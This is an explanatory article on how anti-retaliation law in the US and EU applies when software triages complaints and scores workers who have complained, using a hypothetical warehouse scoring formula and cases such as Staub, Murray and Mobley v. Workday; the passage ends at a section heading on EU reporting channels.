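# Anti-retaliation law and the design of automated complaint and appeals systems

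## Retaliation law and automated complaint handling: the basics

Anti-retaliation laws prohibit employers, businesses and public bodies from punishing people for complaining, appealing or reporting wrongdoing. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human decisions in mind, such as when a manager learns of a complaint, resents it and fires the person who made it. Software now sorts many incoming complaints, and other software later scores or ranks the people who filed them, for instance when they apply for a loan or a promotion.

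Suppose a temporary warehouse worker tells the personnel department that her supervisor makes racist remarks. The company's complaint software files her report under "relationship with manager", and an HR officer interviews two people and closes the case. Four months later, a different program ranks temporary staff for permanent contracts, partly by the number of personnel cases on each worker's record, because in past years people with several cases tended to leave early. Her single case puts her just below the cut-off. She would have got the job if she hadn't complained, but the manager who signs off the list has never heard of her complaint. Whether she has a legal claim depends on which law applies and how it treats a decision that nobody made with her complaint in mind.

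### The parts of a retaliation claim

A complainant is a person who has filed a complaint, appeal, grievance, dispute or whistleblower report. To win a retaliation case, a complainant usually has to establish protected activity, a materially adverse action, and a causal connection between the two. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal job discrimination law, lists these elements in its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016).

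Protected activity is an act, such as filing a complaint, for which the law forbids punishment. US discrimination law recognizes two forms, "participation" and "opposition". Participation means taking part in a formal process, for example by filing a charge or testifying. Opposition means objecting to conduct that the discrimination laws forbid, and it is a broad category. The EEOC's examples include answering questions in an employer's internal investigation, refusing an order to hand out assignments by race, and asking for an accommodation for a disability. A complainant who reasonably and in good faith believes the conduct was unlawful is protected even if it later turns out to have been lawful.

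Both points matter to system designers. A complaint closed with the code "unfounded" may still have been protected activity. Much protected activity never passes through a complaint form. For example, a request for an accommodation may be in the leave system or a manager's inbox.

Adverse action is treatment harmful enough to count as retaliation, and the threshold varies from law to law. Dismissal is the obvious case, but the EEOC's examples also include workplace surveillance, abusive scheduling and a disproportionate workload. Many employers now leave scheduling and monitoring to software. The EEOC's definition also covers action against someone who "may engage" in protected activity, so an employer can retaliate before anyone complains. A program that gave worse shifts to employees it predicted were likely to sue would raise this problem.

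Automated decisions cause the most trouble with the causal link between the complaint and the harm. The required link varies by law, from but-for causation (the harm would not have happened without the complaint) to a contributing factor (the complaint played some part, even a small one). Many laws also have a knowledge requirement, meaning that the decision-maker must have known of the complaint. The EEOC lists an employer's ignorance of the protected activity among the facts that may defeat a claim. In the warehouse, the manager did not know about the complaint, but the company's database held its case number, date and outcome.

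The EEOC stresses that an employer may still discipline a complainant for poor work or misconduct. It also advises that when a manager recommends punishing someone who has recently complained, the employer can lower the risk by independently evaluating whether the punishment is appropriate. This advice is harder to follow with software than it looks. The easiest way to keep a complaint from influencing a decision is to hide it from everyone involved, but someone has to know about the complaint to recognize that the case needs independent review.

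### Why complainants have protection

According to the EEOC, anti-retaliation rules exist because laws against discrimination work only if workers and job applicants dare to object when an employer breaks them. No agency can watch every workplace, so it learns of most violations from people who report them. If the first person to report loses her job, her colleagues will be afraid to report. The same reasoning applies to a borrower who finds an error in a credit file or a civil servant who finds fraud.

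Retaliation has also been the most common allegation in US job discrimination charges since fiscal year 2009. The share of charges alleging retaliation rose from 44.5% in 2015 to 55.8% in 2020, according to EEOC data reported by Insurance Journal (2021), and was 56.8% in 2023. It fell sharply to 47.8% in fiscal year 2024, when 42,301 of the 88,531 charges the EEOC received alleged retaliation. Total charges rose by 9% that year, which implies that the number of retaliation charges fell by about 4,000. The EEOC's *Enforcement and Litigation Statistics* give yearly counts from 1997 through 2025.

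A charge is only an allegation, and one charge can allege several things. For proven violations, the EEOC has figures on the US federal government as an employer. Between 2009 and 2015, retaliation made up between 42% and 53% of all findings that it had violated discrimination law. None of these numbers measures how often software was involved.

### Three families of law

Anti-retaliation rules fall roughly into three families.

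| Family | Who has protection | Against whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employees, job applicants, union members | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964: an employer may not demote a worker for filing a discrimination charge |
| Consumer | Borrowers and some other customers | Lenders and some other businesses | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: a lender may not refuse a loan because the applicant, in good faith, disputed an error in her credit report |
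| Public sector | Public employees and, under some rules, members of the public | Government agencies and officials | US No FEAR Act of 2002: federal agencies answer for reprisals against staff who blow the whistle or complain of discrimination |

The rows overlap. For example, a federal employee who complains of discrimination belongs in both the first and the last. Employment law has the most detailed rules and by far the most cases. Consumer protection has more gaps. US federal law has no general rule against dropping a customer who complains a lot, though it has rules for particular dealings such as credit.

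Unlike the other two examples, the No FEAR Act requires every federal agency to post summary statistics on the discrimination complaints its staff file, as the Department of Energy's *No FEAR Act Data* (2011) explains. Outsiders can therefore follow complaint numbers at a federal agency over time, whereas a private employer's grievance log normally stays private unless a lawsuit forces its disclosure.

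### From intake to closure

A complaint system in a personnel department, a bank or a benefits office usually has five stages, and software can do some or all of the work at each.

1. **Intake.** A web form, chatbot or mailbox takes in the complaint. The system creates a record with a name, a date and the text.
2. **Classification.** A program or a clerk assigns a category, such as "pay", "harassment" or "billing error".
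3. **Priority.** The system gives the complaint a score or a deadline and places it in a queue.
4. **Decision.** A person or a program upholds the complaint, rejects it or passes it on.
5. **Closure.** The system notifies the complainant, stores an outcome code and archives the file.

Triage is the classification and prioritisation of complaints by type, urgency or credibility before anyone decides them. The label "relationship with manager" may send the warehouse worker's report to a line manager, when "race discrimination" would have sent it to a trained investigator. An auditor who later searches the log for discrimination complaints would also miss the report. In a 2026 survey of British HR professionals by Brightmine, an HR information service, relationship with a manager was the most common type of grievance, at 67%, ahead of bullying or harassment at 52%, according to The Global Recruiter's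 *AI-assisted Workplace Grievances Surge*. Many real complaints would fit both categories.

Sorting complaints by credibility is also risky because a program can easily count a person's previous complaints. If it marks down repeat complainants, it treats their earlier protected activity as a reason to doubt them.

After a complaint is closed, the case count, outcome code and date remain in the company's data. Each can become a proxy, a data field that reveals or stands in for the fact that someone complained. The warehouse's contract-ranking program used such a proxy.

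### Two places where harm can arise

A complainant can be harmed by how her complaint is handled or by later decisions about her. The law and the evidence differ a good deal between these two kinds of harm.

Complaint handling can itself cause harm through a long wait, a wrong category, or a rejection that no person has read. These harms can be serious, especially when the complaint concerns a medical treatment or a suspended income. But it is hard to describe a slow answer as punishment for complaining, because everyone in the queue has complained. This also means an investigator has no non-complainants in the queue to compare them with. The useful comparisons are between repeat and first-time complainants, or between people who accuse a senior manager and people who report a broken heater.

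Some laws ban "interference" as well as retaliation, and that ban can also cover bad complaint handling. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example, an employer may not coerce, intimidate, threaten or otherwise interfere with people who exercise their rights under the Act. One of the EEOC's examples is a manager who will grant an accommodation only if the employee withdraws her formal request for it. An online portal that did not process a request until the employee withdrew an earlier appeal would closely resemble that example.

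Later decisions fit the classic pattern of retaliation much better. The complainant loses a contract, shift, loan or account, and can be compared with people who went through the same process but did not complain. The EEOC lists comparative evidence, along with suspicious timing and shifting explanations, among the facts that may support a finding of retaliation. The decision is hard to trace back to the complaint, because the complaint is stored in one system and the decision is made in another, sometimes from a different vendor. The people who run the second system may not know that one of its inputs came from the first.

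### AI-drafted complaints and the pressure to automate

Employers in Britain and the rest of Europe report a steep rise in complaints that employees wrote with the help of AI. In November 2025, Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) gave the results of the law firm's poll of 200 HR professionals, 60% of whom suspected AI in at least one grievance. The surveys of 2026 asked about growth, and most employers said yes:

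- 87% of organisations in the Brightmine survey had seen more AI-assisted grievances in the past year.
- 70% of the 921 HR professionals and business leaders polled during a July webinar had seen an increase, and 37% a significant one, according to WorkNest's *Seven in ten employers report rise in AI-assisted grievances*. WorkNest is an employment law and HR adviser.
- 74% reported more use of AI to prepare complaints, grievances or legal claims in a survey by the employment law firm Littler, a result that comes from LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), a sponsored post. Littler (2026) questioned nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and HR leaders across Europe in August and September.

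The consulting and insurance firm Gallagher got a lower figure from a narrower question in its survey of 501 UK employers. Among those with more bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named AI-drafted complaints as a contributing factor, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*.

These data are not strong. All the firms sell advice, information or insurance to employers, who may be more likely to buy if they feel threatened. People at an HR webinar are not a random sample, and Brightmine (2026) recruited volunteers by promising them a free copy of the results. A more basic problem is that the respondents were guessing. HR officers infer AI drafting from signs such as great length, many headings, legal terms and American spelling, which Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026) lists as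 clues. Still, the surveys used different samples and all suggest a rise, so the rise is probably real, though its size is unknown.

AI tools may help some employees raise complaints. An employment law expert quoted in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) said that tools such as ChatGPT make the grievance process "more accessible". In Brightmine's survey, 48.3% of HR professionals agreed that AI can help employees who are unsure how to raise a concern.

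For HR departments, though, the workload is growing. In the same survey, 71% of organisations had received more grievances over two years, and 71% said that grievances were taking longer to resolve. Few can hand the work to line managers, since only 36% of the HR professionals thought that line managers had the skills to handle grievances informally. Another option is to hire more HR staff, and advertised posts for HR and industrial relations officers in the UK rose by 25.4% in six months, from 5,641 to 7,072, according to Business Quarter's *HR recruitment rises amid complex grievances* (2026).

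Employers' other response is to use AI themselves. Mason (2026), in *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, quotes an HR professional whose department uses it to break down long complaints that often look baseless, a practice they call "fighting fire with fire". Others told Brightmine that they use it to draft replies or meeting agendas. Mason thinks this is a poor use of everyone's time and would rather employers gave staff clearer guidance on how to write a grievance. Only 5.9% of organisations give guidance on using AI to write one.

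None of these surveys measured how many employers let software rank or reject grievances, so the move from AI summaries to automated triage is an inference, but the two are close. If a program reduces a twelve-page letter to five points and the investigator reads only those points, the program has already done some of the sorting. The pressure is similar outside the workplace, where complaints about US credit reports have also grown.

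The most worrying shortcut would be to treat signs of AI drafting as signs of a weak case. Mason notes that HR staff often take a poor view of AI-written grievances, and a triage model trained on their past decisions could learn to rank long, legalistic letters lower. This would most hurt employees who could not have written the letter alone. According to the Wales HR Network article, an employer has the same duty to deal fairly with a grievance when AI drafted it. Under the EEOC's reading of US law, a rambling letter full of misquoted statutes can be protected activity, just as a short, plain one can, if the sender reasonably believed that the conduct they complained about was unlawful.

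## US employment law when software disciplines a worker who complained

The Supreme Court has set most of the US tests for workplace retaliation in four decisions since 2006. They cover how much harm counts as retaliation, how strong the causal link between the complaint and the harm must be, and what happens when one manager's grudge influences another manager's decision. All four cases concerned human decision-makers. To show how the tests apply to software, this section uses the example of another warehouse, where a program scores order pickers and dismisses those who score too low.

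The score covers the last four weeks. Seventy percent of it is the picker's speed, as a percentage of the target, averaged over all paid hours. The other thirty percent is the supervisor's rating out of five, also as a percentage. Anyone who drops below 85 gets a dismissal letter. One picker always hits the target and has a rating of 4, so he scores 94. Then he reports that his supervisor is keeping damaged racking in use. Investigators interview him for 16 of his 160 paid hours, during which he picks nothing, and his supervisor cuts his rating to 3.

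| Effect of the complaint | Speed | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 94 |
| Interviews only | 90% | 80% | 87 |
| Lower rating only | 100% | 60% | 88 |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 81 |

The program dismisses him at 81. It has no "complaint" field, and nobody reads the letter before it goes out.

### Which law covers the complaint

The picker's safety report falls under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, one of the weaker US protections. He has 30 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and only the Secretary of Labor can take his employer to court. Since 2021 the Labor Department has read the section as requiring but-for causation. If he spoke up with colleagues or on their behalf, the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) may also protect him.

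The four Supreme Court decisions interpret other statutes, so they would apply only if he had reported something slightly different. If he had said that the company left damaged racking only in the aisles where it put its Black workers, he would have been opposing race discrimination, and Title VII would protect him. If he had said that the company, whose shares trade publicly, was hiding its accident costs from investors, he could come under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. His chances in court would differ a great deal between these versions, even though the program would do the same thing in each.

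### How much harm is enough

Sheila White drove a forklift at a Tennessee rail yard. After she complained about her foreman's sexist remarks, the railway moved her to harder and dirtier track work, and it later suspended her for 37 days without pay. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006) the Supreme Court held that both the reassignment and the suspension could count as retaliation, even though she kept her job and eventually got the lost wages back. An action is harmful enough to count if it could well dissuade a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination. Petty slights don't qualify, but the harm depends partly on the worker's circumstances. For example, a new shift pattern that matters little to most employees may matter a lot to a mother of young children.

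Dismissal easily meets this standard. A rating cut from 4 to 3 might not if it had no other consequences. The interview hours look even less like harm, since the company paid him for them. But if his colleagues learned that every hour with an investigator moved them closer to dismissal, many would refuse to give a statement. A court could therefore treat the scoring rule itself as an adverse action. The company could easily fix the rule by dividing his output by the 144 hours in which he was free to pick. His score would then be 88, and he would keep his job despite the lower rating.

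### But-for causation is easier to prove with a formula

Under Title VII, a worker who alleges discrimination can win by showing that race or sex was one motive among several. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a worker who alleges retaliation must instead prove but-for causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted if the worker had not complained. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, worried that an employee who expected to be fired might file a groundless complaint to prevent it.

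Lawyers usually regard the but-for test as the harder one for workers. With a human manager, applying it means guessing what she would have done if she had never heard of the complaint. With a fixed formula, anyone who has the data can calculate the result without the complaint, which is the idea behind the replay test. The picker would have scored 94 without the complaint, so the complaint is a but-for cause. The interviews and the rating are also but-for causes, because removing either one puts his score back above 85. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that an event can have several but-for causes.

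The same arithmetic can defeat a claim. If his normal speed had been only 85% of the target, he would have scored 83.5 without the complaint and about 72 with it. The complaint would have lowered his score, but he would have lost his job anyway.

Even if the software calculates a worker's output correctly, that doesn't settle whether dismissing him was retaliation. Title VII forbids an employer to act against a worker "because he has opposed" discrimination. The company would answer that its formula treats an hour with an investigator like an hour of first-aid training, so it dismissed him for low output and not for complaining. US courts usually deal with such disputes through the knowledge requirement, under which the worker must show that the employer knew about his complaint.

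### What the decision-maker has to know

In *Dominguez v. Weiser Security Services, Inc.* (2026), Judge Tymkovich wrote a strict ruling on this point for the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and five other states.

Juan Dominguez was a guard and shift supervisor for a security company at a Halliburton site. On June 10, 2020, the company's head of HR interviewed him about a colleague's race complaint against the site manager, Joseph Yates. Dominguez told her that Yates also favored female guards. Six days later, a branch manager, Mike Strickland, decided to fire him. One of Strickland's reasons was that Dominguez had skipped a Saturday training session. Yates had told Strickland that he ordered Dominguez to attend. Dominguez denied it, and the company produced no admissible evidence of the order.

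Dominguez lost without a trial, even though the timing was suspicious and the stated reason looked false. The head of HR had not told Strickland or Yates what he said, and the court would not let a jury guess that one of them had found out. Yates and Strickland talked regularly, but that showed only that they had a chance to pass information on. Tymkovich accepted that the Saturday story pointed to some bad motive, but the motive could have been dislike or a wish to shift blame rather than retaliation.

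The case was weak partly because of how Dominguez pursued it, and a better-prepared one might have gone further. He had made the same allegation to Strickland in person some months earlier, while Yates was on medical leave, but he sued only over the June 10 report. He also never developed evidence from Yates about what the two managers had said to each other.

The reasoning still matters for software. The court said that if Strickland did not know of the report, the report could not have been the but-for reason for the firing. That inference is sensible for people, since a complaint that a manager has never heard of can't normally make him angry. But it is wrong for the warehouse program, where the complaint lowers the score by 13 points whether or not anyone knows about it.

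Whether a company "knows" about a complaint when only its software has processed the record seems to be an open question, since none of these decisions involved software. *Dominguez* suggests an answer that is discouraging for workers. The company knew about the complaint in an ordinary sense, because its head of HR knew what Dominguez had said, but that was not enough because the head of HR didn't make the decision. A record that no person has opened seems to be even weaker evidence of knowledge.

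Other courts are less strict about who must know of the complaint. In *Gordon v. New York City Board of Education* (2000), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that general corporate knowledge satisfies the requirement, although a manager's ignorance of the complaint can still be evidence that it did not cause the discipline. The picker told the company himself, so in New York he would probably meet the requirement without having to argue that software can have knowledge.

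He could also argue that the people who designed the score were the decision-makers in his case. They may never have heard of him, but they chose to average over all paid hours and could have foreseen that interviews would count against anyone who gave them. His argument would be much stronger if someone in HR had pointed this out and the company had kept the formula anyway. Logs would also help, because many systems record which fields a program read and when, whereas a manager can deny having heard a rumor.

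### The program as cat's paw

The supervisor's rating is different because a person chose it. In the relevant case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors resented the military duties of Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist. One gave him a written warning, and the other told the hospital's head of HR that Staub had violated the warning's terms. The head of HR, who had nothing against reservists, reviewed his file and fired him.

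The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable. Under the "cat's paw" theory, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility, intending the worker to suffer for it, and that act is a direct enough cause of the final decision. Staub sued under a law that protects military service, which requires only that hostility be a motivating factor. For Title VII retaliation, Tymkovich required the biased act to be a but-for cause.

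A scoring program can easily fill the role of the head of HR in such a claim. If the supervisor knew that the picker had reported him and cut the picker's rating to get rid of him, the supervisor supplied both the knowledge and the motive. The program only multiplied the rating by 0.3. The rating was also a but-for cause, since the picker would have scored 87 without the cut. This is the picker's best claim under Title VII, and it doesn't depend on whether software can know about a complaint.

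The worker could still lose a cat's paw argument on the evidence, as Dominguez did because he could not show that Yates knew of his report. Intent is also hard to prove if the company keeps its weights secret, because the supervisor can say he did not know that a score of 3 would lead to anyone losing a job.

The hospital in *Staub* argued that its head of HR had looked into the matter herself, but the Court refused to treat this as an automatic defense. An employer can still be liable if its review relies on the biased report without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it. A manager who only confirms that 81 is less than 85 has therefore not checked the rating for bias. To do that, she would have to find out who gave the rating and learn that the picker had just reported that person. A system could make this check routine by sending any dismissal that depends on such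 a rating to a reviewer outside the supervisor's reporting line.

The theory can't reach the interview hours. Nobody used them to hurt him.

Its exact scope may also change. In Sellman (2026), an application to the Supreme Court, a worker who had lost in the Tenth Circuit said that the appeals courts disagree about the standard. The Tenth Circuit does not always side with employers. It revived the claims of a doctor who said that a hospital had fired him for reporting the harassment of nurses, according to a law firm's summary, Buchalter's *Byrnes v. St. Catherine Hospital* (2025). The version of the cat's paw test in *Dominguez* comes from that decision.

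### Contributing factor, without intent

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where he had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and won at trial. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

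In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower must prove that his report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, but not that anyone meant to punish him. Justice Sotomayor's opinion applies this rule even to an employer who moves a whistleblower out of kindness, believing he would be happier in a job without reporting duties. Once the worker has proved that the report was a contributing factor, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A similar rule applies to federal employees who blow the whistle.

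*Murray* suits software better than the other three decisions because it doesn't require proof of intent, and a formula has none. If the picker had reported fraud, his lawyer would show that the interviews and the rating lowered his score, and the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would lose, because its own formula gives him 94 without their effect. If he had been a slow worker and the same calculation gave 83.5, the company would have a strong defense. An employer that can't rerun the program, because the vendor has updated it or nobody kept the inputs, might not be able to meet that burden. A company that expects such claims therefore has a good reason to store every input and every version of the model.

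*Murray* removed the need to prove intent, but the Labor Department's rules for these cases still require evidence that the employer knew or suspected that the worker had reported something. The report must also have actually contributed to the decision. In 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict a second time because the trial judge had let the jury count anything that "tended to affect" the decision. A formula that uses the report is good evidence that the report contributed.

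### Can effects alone prove retaliation?

If an auditor found that the program dismissed complainants at twice the rate of comparable pickers who never complained, that would almost certainly not be enough to prove retaliation under Title VII. The statute's disparate impact provision covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not having complained. In *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* (2005), a case about sex discrimination in schools, the Supreme Court called retaliation "by definition, an intentional act". *Murray* relaxed the intent requirement for fraud whistleblowers, but each of them must still show that his report contributed to what happened to him. The auditor's figures could help prove causation in a particular case but could not substitute for that proof.

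Labor law comes closer to judging an employer's conduct by its effects. The NLRA bans interference with workers who act together. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji explain the test in *Who's Got the Power?*, a July 2026 white paper from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. Unusual surveillance is unlawful if it would likely hinder workers from acting together or scare them out of it. An employer can also break the law by giving the impression of surveillance, and in one case it made no difference whether the video camera had a tape in it.

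An older case, *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967), is even closer to the picker's problem. A company gave vacation pay to everyone who had reported for work on a certain day, which fell during a strike. The rule mentioned only attendance, but it excluded the strikers. The labor board won without evidence of anti-union motive because the company offered no legitimate reason for the rule. The Supreme Court added that proof of motive is unnecessary when discriminatory conduct is "inherently destructive" of important employee rights, even if the employer has a business reason.

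The attendance date was a proxy for striking, much as the interview hours are a proxy for complaining. But Great Dane knew there was a strike, and a warehouse has an obvious business reason for measuring output. The labor board also requires more proof for an ordinary dismissal. The worker must first show that the employer knew of the protected activity and that hostility to it played a part in the dismissal. Only then must the employer prove that it would have acted the same way regardless.

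### Whether the existing tests are enough

Arguably, US law needs no new rule for these cases, because retaliation law regulates employers whatever tools they use. The warehouse company chose the inputs, the weights and the cut-off. It shouldn't escape liability by leaving the last step to a program, just as the hospital in *Staub* didn't escape it by leaving that step to the head of HR. Formulas also leave better evidence than managers' decisions do.

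This argument seems right for the supervisor's rating but not for the interview hours, at least under Title VII in the Tenth Circuit. The picker demonstrably lost his job because of his complaint, but nobody who could have stopped the dismissal knew of the complaint or wanted to punish him for it. The part of his claim based on the interview hours therefore fails on the ordinary reading of *Dominguez*.

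A court could close this gap without new legislation, though a legislature could do so more cleanly. *Dominguez* treats knowledge as a precondition for causation, so courts have less reason to require knowledge when a formula proves causation directly. But the Tenth Circuit also requires that the decision-maker acted out of a desire to retaliate, which a formula cannot establish.

Frerick and colleagues raise a more practical problem, which is that workers often don't know what data their employer holds, and federal law doesn't generally require employers to disclose surveillance. An employer can record protected activity, keep the data, and use it months later, when the timing no longer looks suspicious. They also imagine a scheduling algorithm that happens to penalize the shift overlaps and small talk that workers use to organize. A worker penalized this way would have to show how the tool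 works as well as how it treated him. A real picker would find it very hard to draw up the picker's table at the start of this section.

### Suing the company that made the software

The warehouse probably bought its scoring program, so the picker might want to sue the vendor. The leading case on vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

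*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) explains that the plaintiff's theory against Workday depends on Title VII's definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. Under this theory, a vendor that takes over part of the hiring could itself be liable. Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024, reasoning that Workday's software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

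Workday has kept contesting the case. HR Dive reported that in January 2026 the company argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. In June the judge denied most of Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The claims under California law survived, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running log of the lawsuit, which also reported on July 6 that Workday could not take the age question straight to the appeals court. These rulings concerned whether the claims may go forward and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

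The definition of "employer" in *Mobley*, which is not a retaliation case, also governs Title VII's retaliation clause. Chang would hold vendors liable if they take a real part in decisions, but not if they merely supply a tool, such as a database without scoring. Under that test, the maker of the picking score would be liable, but the maker of the company's complaint log would not be unless its product also ranked complaints by credibility.

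This may not help complainants much. The disparate impact claim survived in *Mobley*, but Title VII doesn't offer that theory for retaliation. The court dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, which is closer to what complainants have to prove. The vendor's staff also know even less about the picker's complaint than his managers do. Chang's analysis may be more useful against the employer. He argues that employers keep control over a vendor's software because they can reconfigure, audit or override it, or cancel the contract. If so, the warehouse company could have excluded the interview hours, and it will struggle to blame the vendor for counting them.

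### Complaint data and the prediction of union activity

Except for the rating, the harm in the warehouse was an unintended result of the system's design. Some employers have deliberately used complaint data to estimate where workers might unionize. Frerick and colleagues write that Whole Foods, the supermarket chain owned by Amazon, reportedly kept a heat map of its stores that used more than two dozen metrics, including calls to the HR tipline and violations recorded by OSHA. A report about dangerous racking could raise a store's score on both of these metrics.

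Other tools rate individuals. In 2021 the consultancy IRI gathered information on hospital employees' disciplinary records, finances, family background and union involvement, and scored how likely each employee was to support a union. HireRight, a background-check company, developed a product to predict from social media whether a job applicant would become a whistleblower. In surveys of union organizers, the share of union elections in which the employer used electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999 to 32% in 2021.

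EPIC and its partner both advocate tighter limits on employers, and much of their evidence comes from press reports and from organizers, who aren't neutral. The Whole Foods map does show that complaint records can leave the HR department and be used in a model with a very different purpose. But because the map rated stores rather than individual workers, it doesn't show that the company acted against anyone who had called the tipline.

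The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to predictions, because an employer who acts on a score has only an estimate that a worker will organize, and she may have done nothing yet. The closest authority is probably *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly believed he was working for a mayoral candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because the city's motive mattered, not what he had done. That was a free speech case against a government, but the EEOC's guidance on discrimination law, which covers retaliation before anyone complains, supports a similar approach. An employer who moves a worker because of her union score would similarly be acting on a belief about her.

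Labor law generally lets employers continue monitoring that they began before any organizing, a weakness that favors those who start early. In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed treating monitoring and algorithmic management that interfere with workers' rights as presumptively unlawful, so that employers would have to justify them. Her successors withdrew the memo in February 2025.

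Frerick and colleagues suggest that workers use the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports on employees as well as on borrowers. If an outside firm compiled a worker's score partly from other sources, the employer may need her permission to obtain it and may have to give her a copy before acting on it. A federal agency endorsed much of this reading in 2024 guidance, which the current administration has rescinded. The first lawsuit to rely on this reading, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, began in early 2026. Even if the theory succeeds, it would let workers see the data but would not itself protect them against retaliation. Many workers may also have given their permission when they were hired.

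### The No Robot Bosses Act and state proposals

The *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would address several of the picker's problems. It would stop employers with 11 or more workers from relying exclusively on software for decisions such as firing. A person with suitable experience would have to corroborate the output independently. The worker would get an explanation and a machine-readable copy of the input data within seven days of a decision, and could then dispute the output and appeal to a different person.

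Section 6 of the bill forbids retaliation against workers who complain that an employer has broken the rules on automated decisions, seek help with a privacy concern, take part in an inquiry, or use any other right under the Act. Courts could award between $5,000 and $50,000 for each violation, or up to $100,000 if it was willful or repeated, and could give a worker their job back while the case was pending.

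Section 6 would cover a dispute over the picker's score but not his safety report, which has nothing to do with automated decisions or privacy. The input data might help him more than the retaliation clause, since he would see 16 hours without output and a rating of 3, and could infer what had happened.

Section 6 of the bill applies when an employer retaliates "because" a worker complained, but it has no contributing-factor test, does not shift the burden of proof, and does not define what counts as knowledge of the complaint. The yearly independent tests would look for bias and for discriminatory impact by race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. An employer could pass all of these tests even if its software treated workers who complained badly, unless the tester also checked for this.

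The House bill has been in committee since December 3, 2025 (LegiScan, *No Robot Bosses Act*, 2025). Senators Markey and Schatz introduced a Senate version on June 18, 2026, along with a Stop Spying Bosses Act that would ban using employee data to surveil union activity (Senator Markey's office, *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*, 2026).

States have moved faster, mostly by requiring disclosure. From 2027, Colorado will require notice when software materially influences an important employment decision, and will give the people affected a right to correct their personal data and ask for human review. Connecticut also has a notice law. Illinois has clarified that employers may not use such systems to discriminate by protected characteristics or their proxies, but having complained is not a protected characteristic. Frerick and colleagues find that none of these state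 laws stops an employer from using automated decisions to interfere with organizing, though California's privacy act might.

California nearly adopted a direct rule in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7. The bill would have barred employers from using automated systems to identify, predict or punish workers who exercise their legal rights, and from retaliating against anyone who used the bill's own protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Under an older state law on warehouse quotas, in force since 2022, if a large warehouse acts against a worker within 90 days of his complaint about an unlawful quota, retaliation is presumed and the employer has to rebut it. The presumption would cover a picker who complained about his target, but not one who complained only about the racking.

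## The EU Whistleblower Directive and software that sorts reports

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), presumes retaliation when someone reports a breach of EU law and then suffers harm at work. This presumption is much broader than California's and has no 90-day window. The directive also regulates the channel that receives the report, so it covers both complaint handling and later decisions about the complainant.

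A directive takes effect through national laws, which must meet its minimum standards. All 27 member states now have such a law, though the quality varies, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026). One of the reports she reviews scored the national laws against twenty best-practice standards. The average score was 14.2, and no country met all twenty.

### Who may report, and to whom

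The Directive covers breaches of EU law in fields such as public procurement, financial services, food safety, the environment and data protection. It does not cover ordinary workplace safety or race discrimination, so it would not protect either of the warehouse workers in the earlier examples unless their country had extended it. The order picker would probably be protected if he reported that his company was hiding accident costs from investors.

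Within those fields, the directive protects not only employees but also self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. Platform workers have further rights under a separate directive. Reporters need only have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Each country decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports, but an anonymous reporter who is later identified keeps full protection.

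Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, which an outside firm may run for them. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and designate an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. Whistleblowers may instead go directly to national authorities, whose external channels have similar deadlines but can take six months in justified cases.

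Only the staff authorised to handle reports may learn who the reporter is, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could deduce her identity, even indirectly. This is probably the hardest part of the Directive for software to satisfy.

### A report enters the channel

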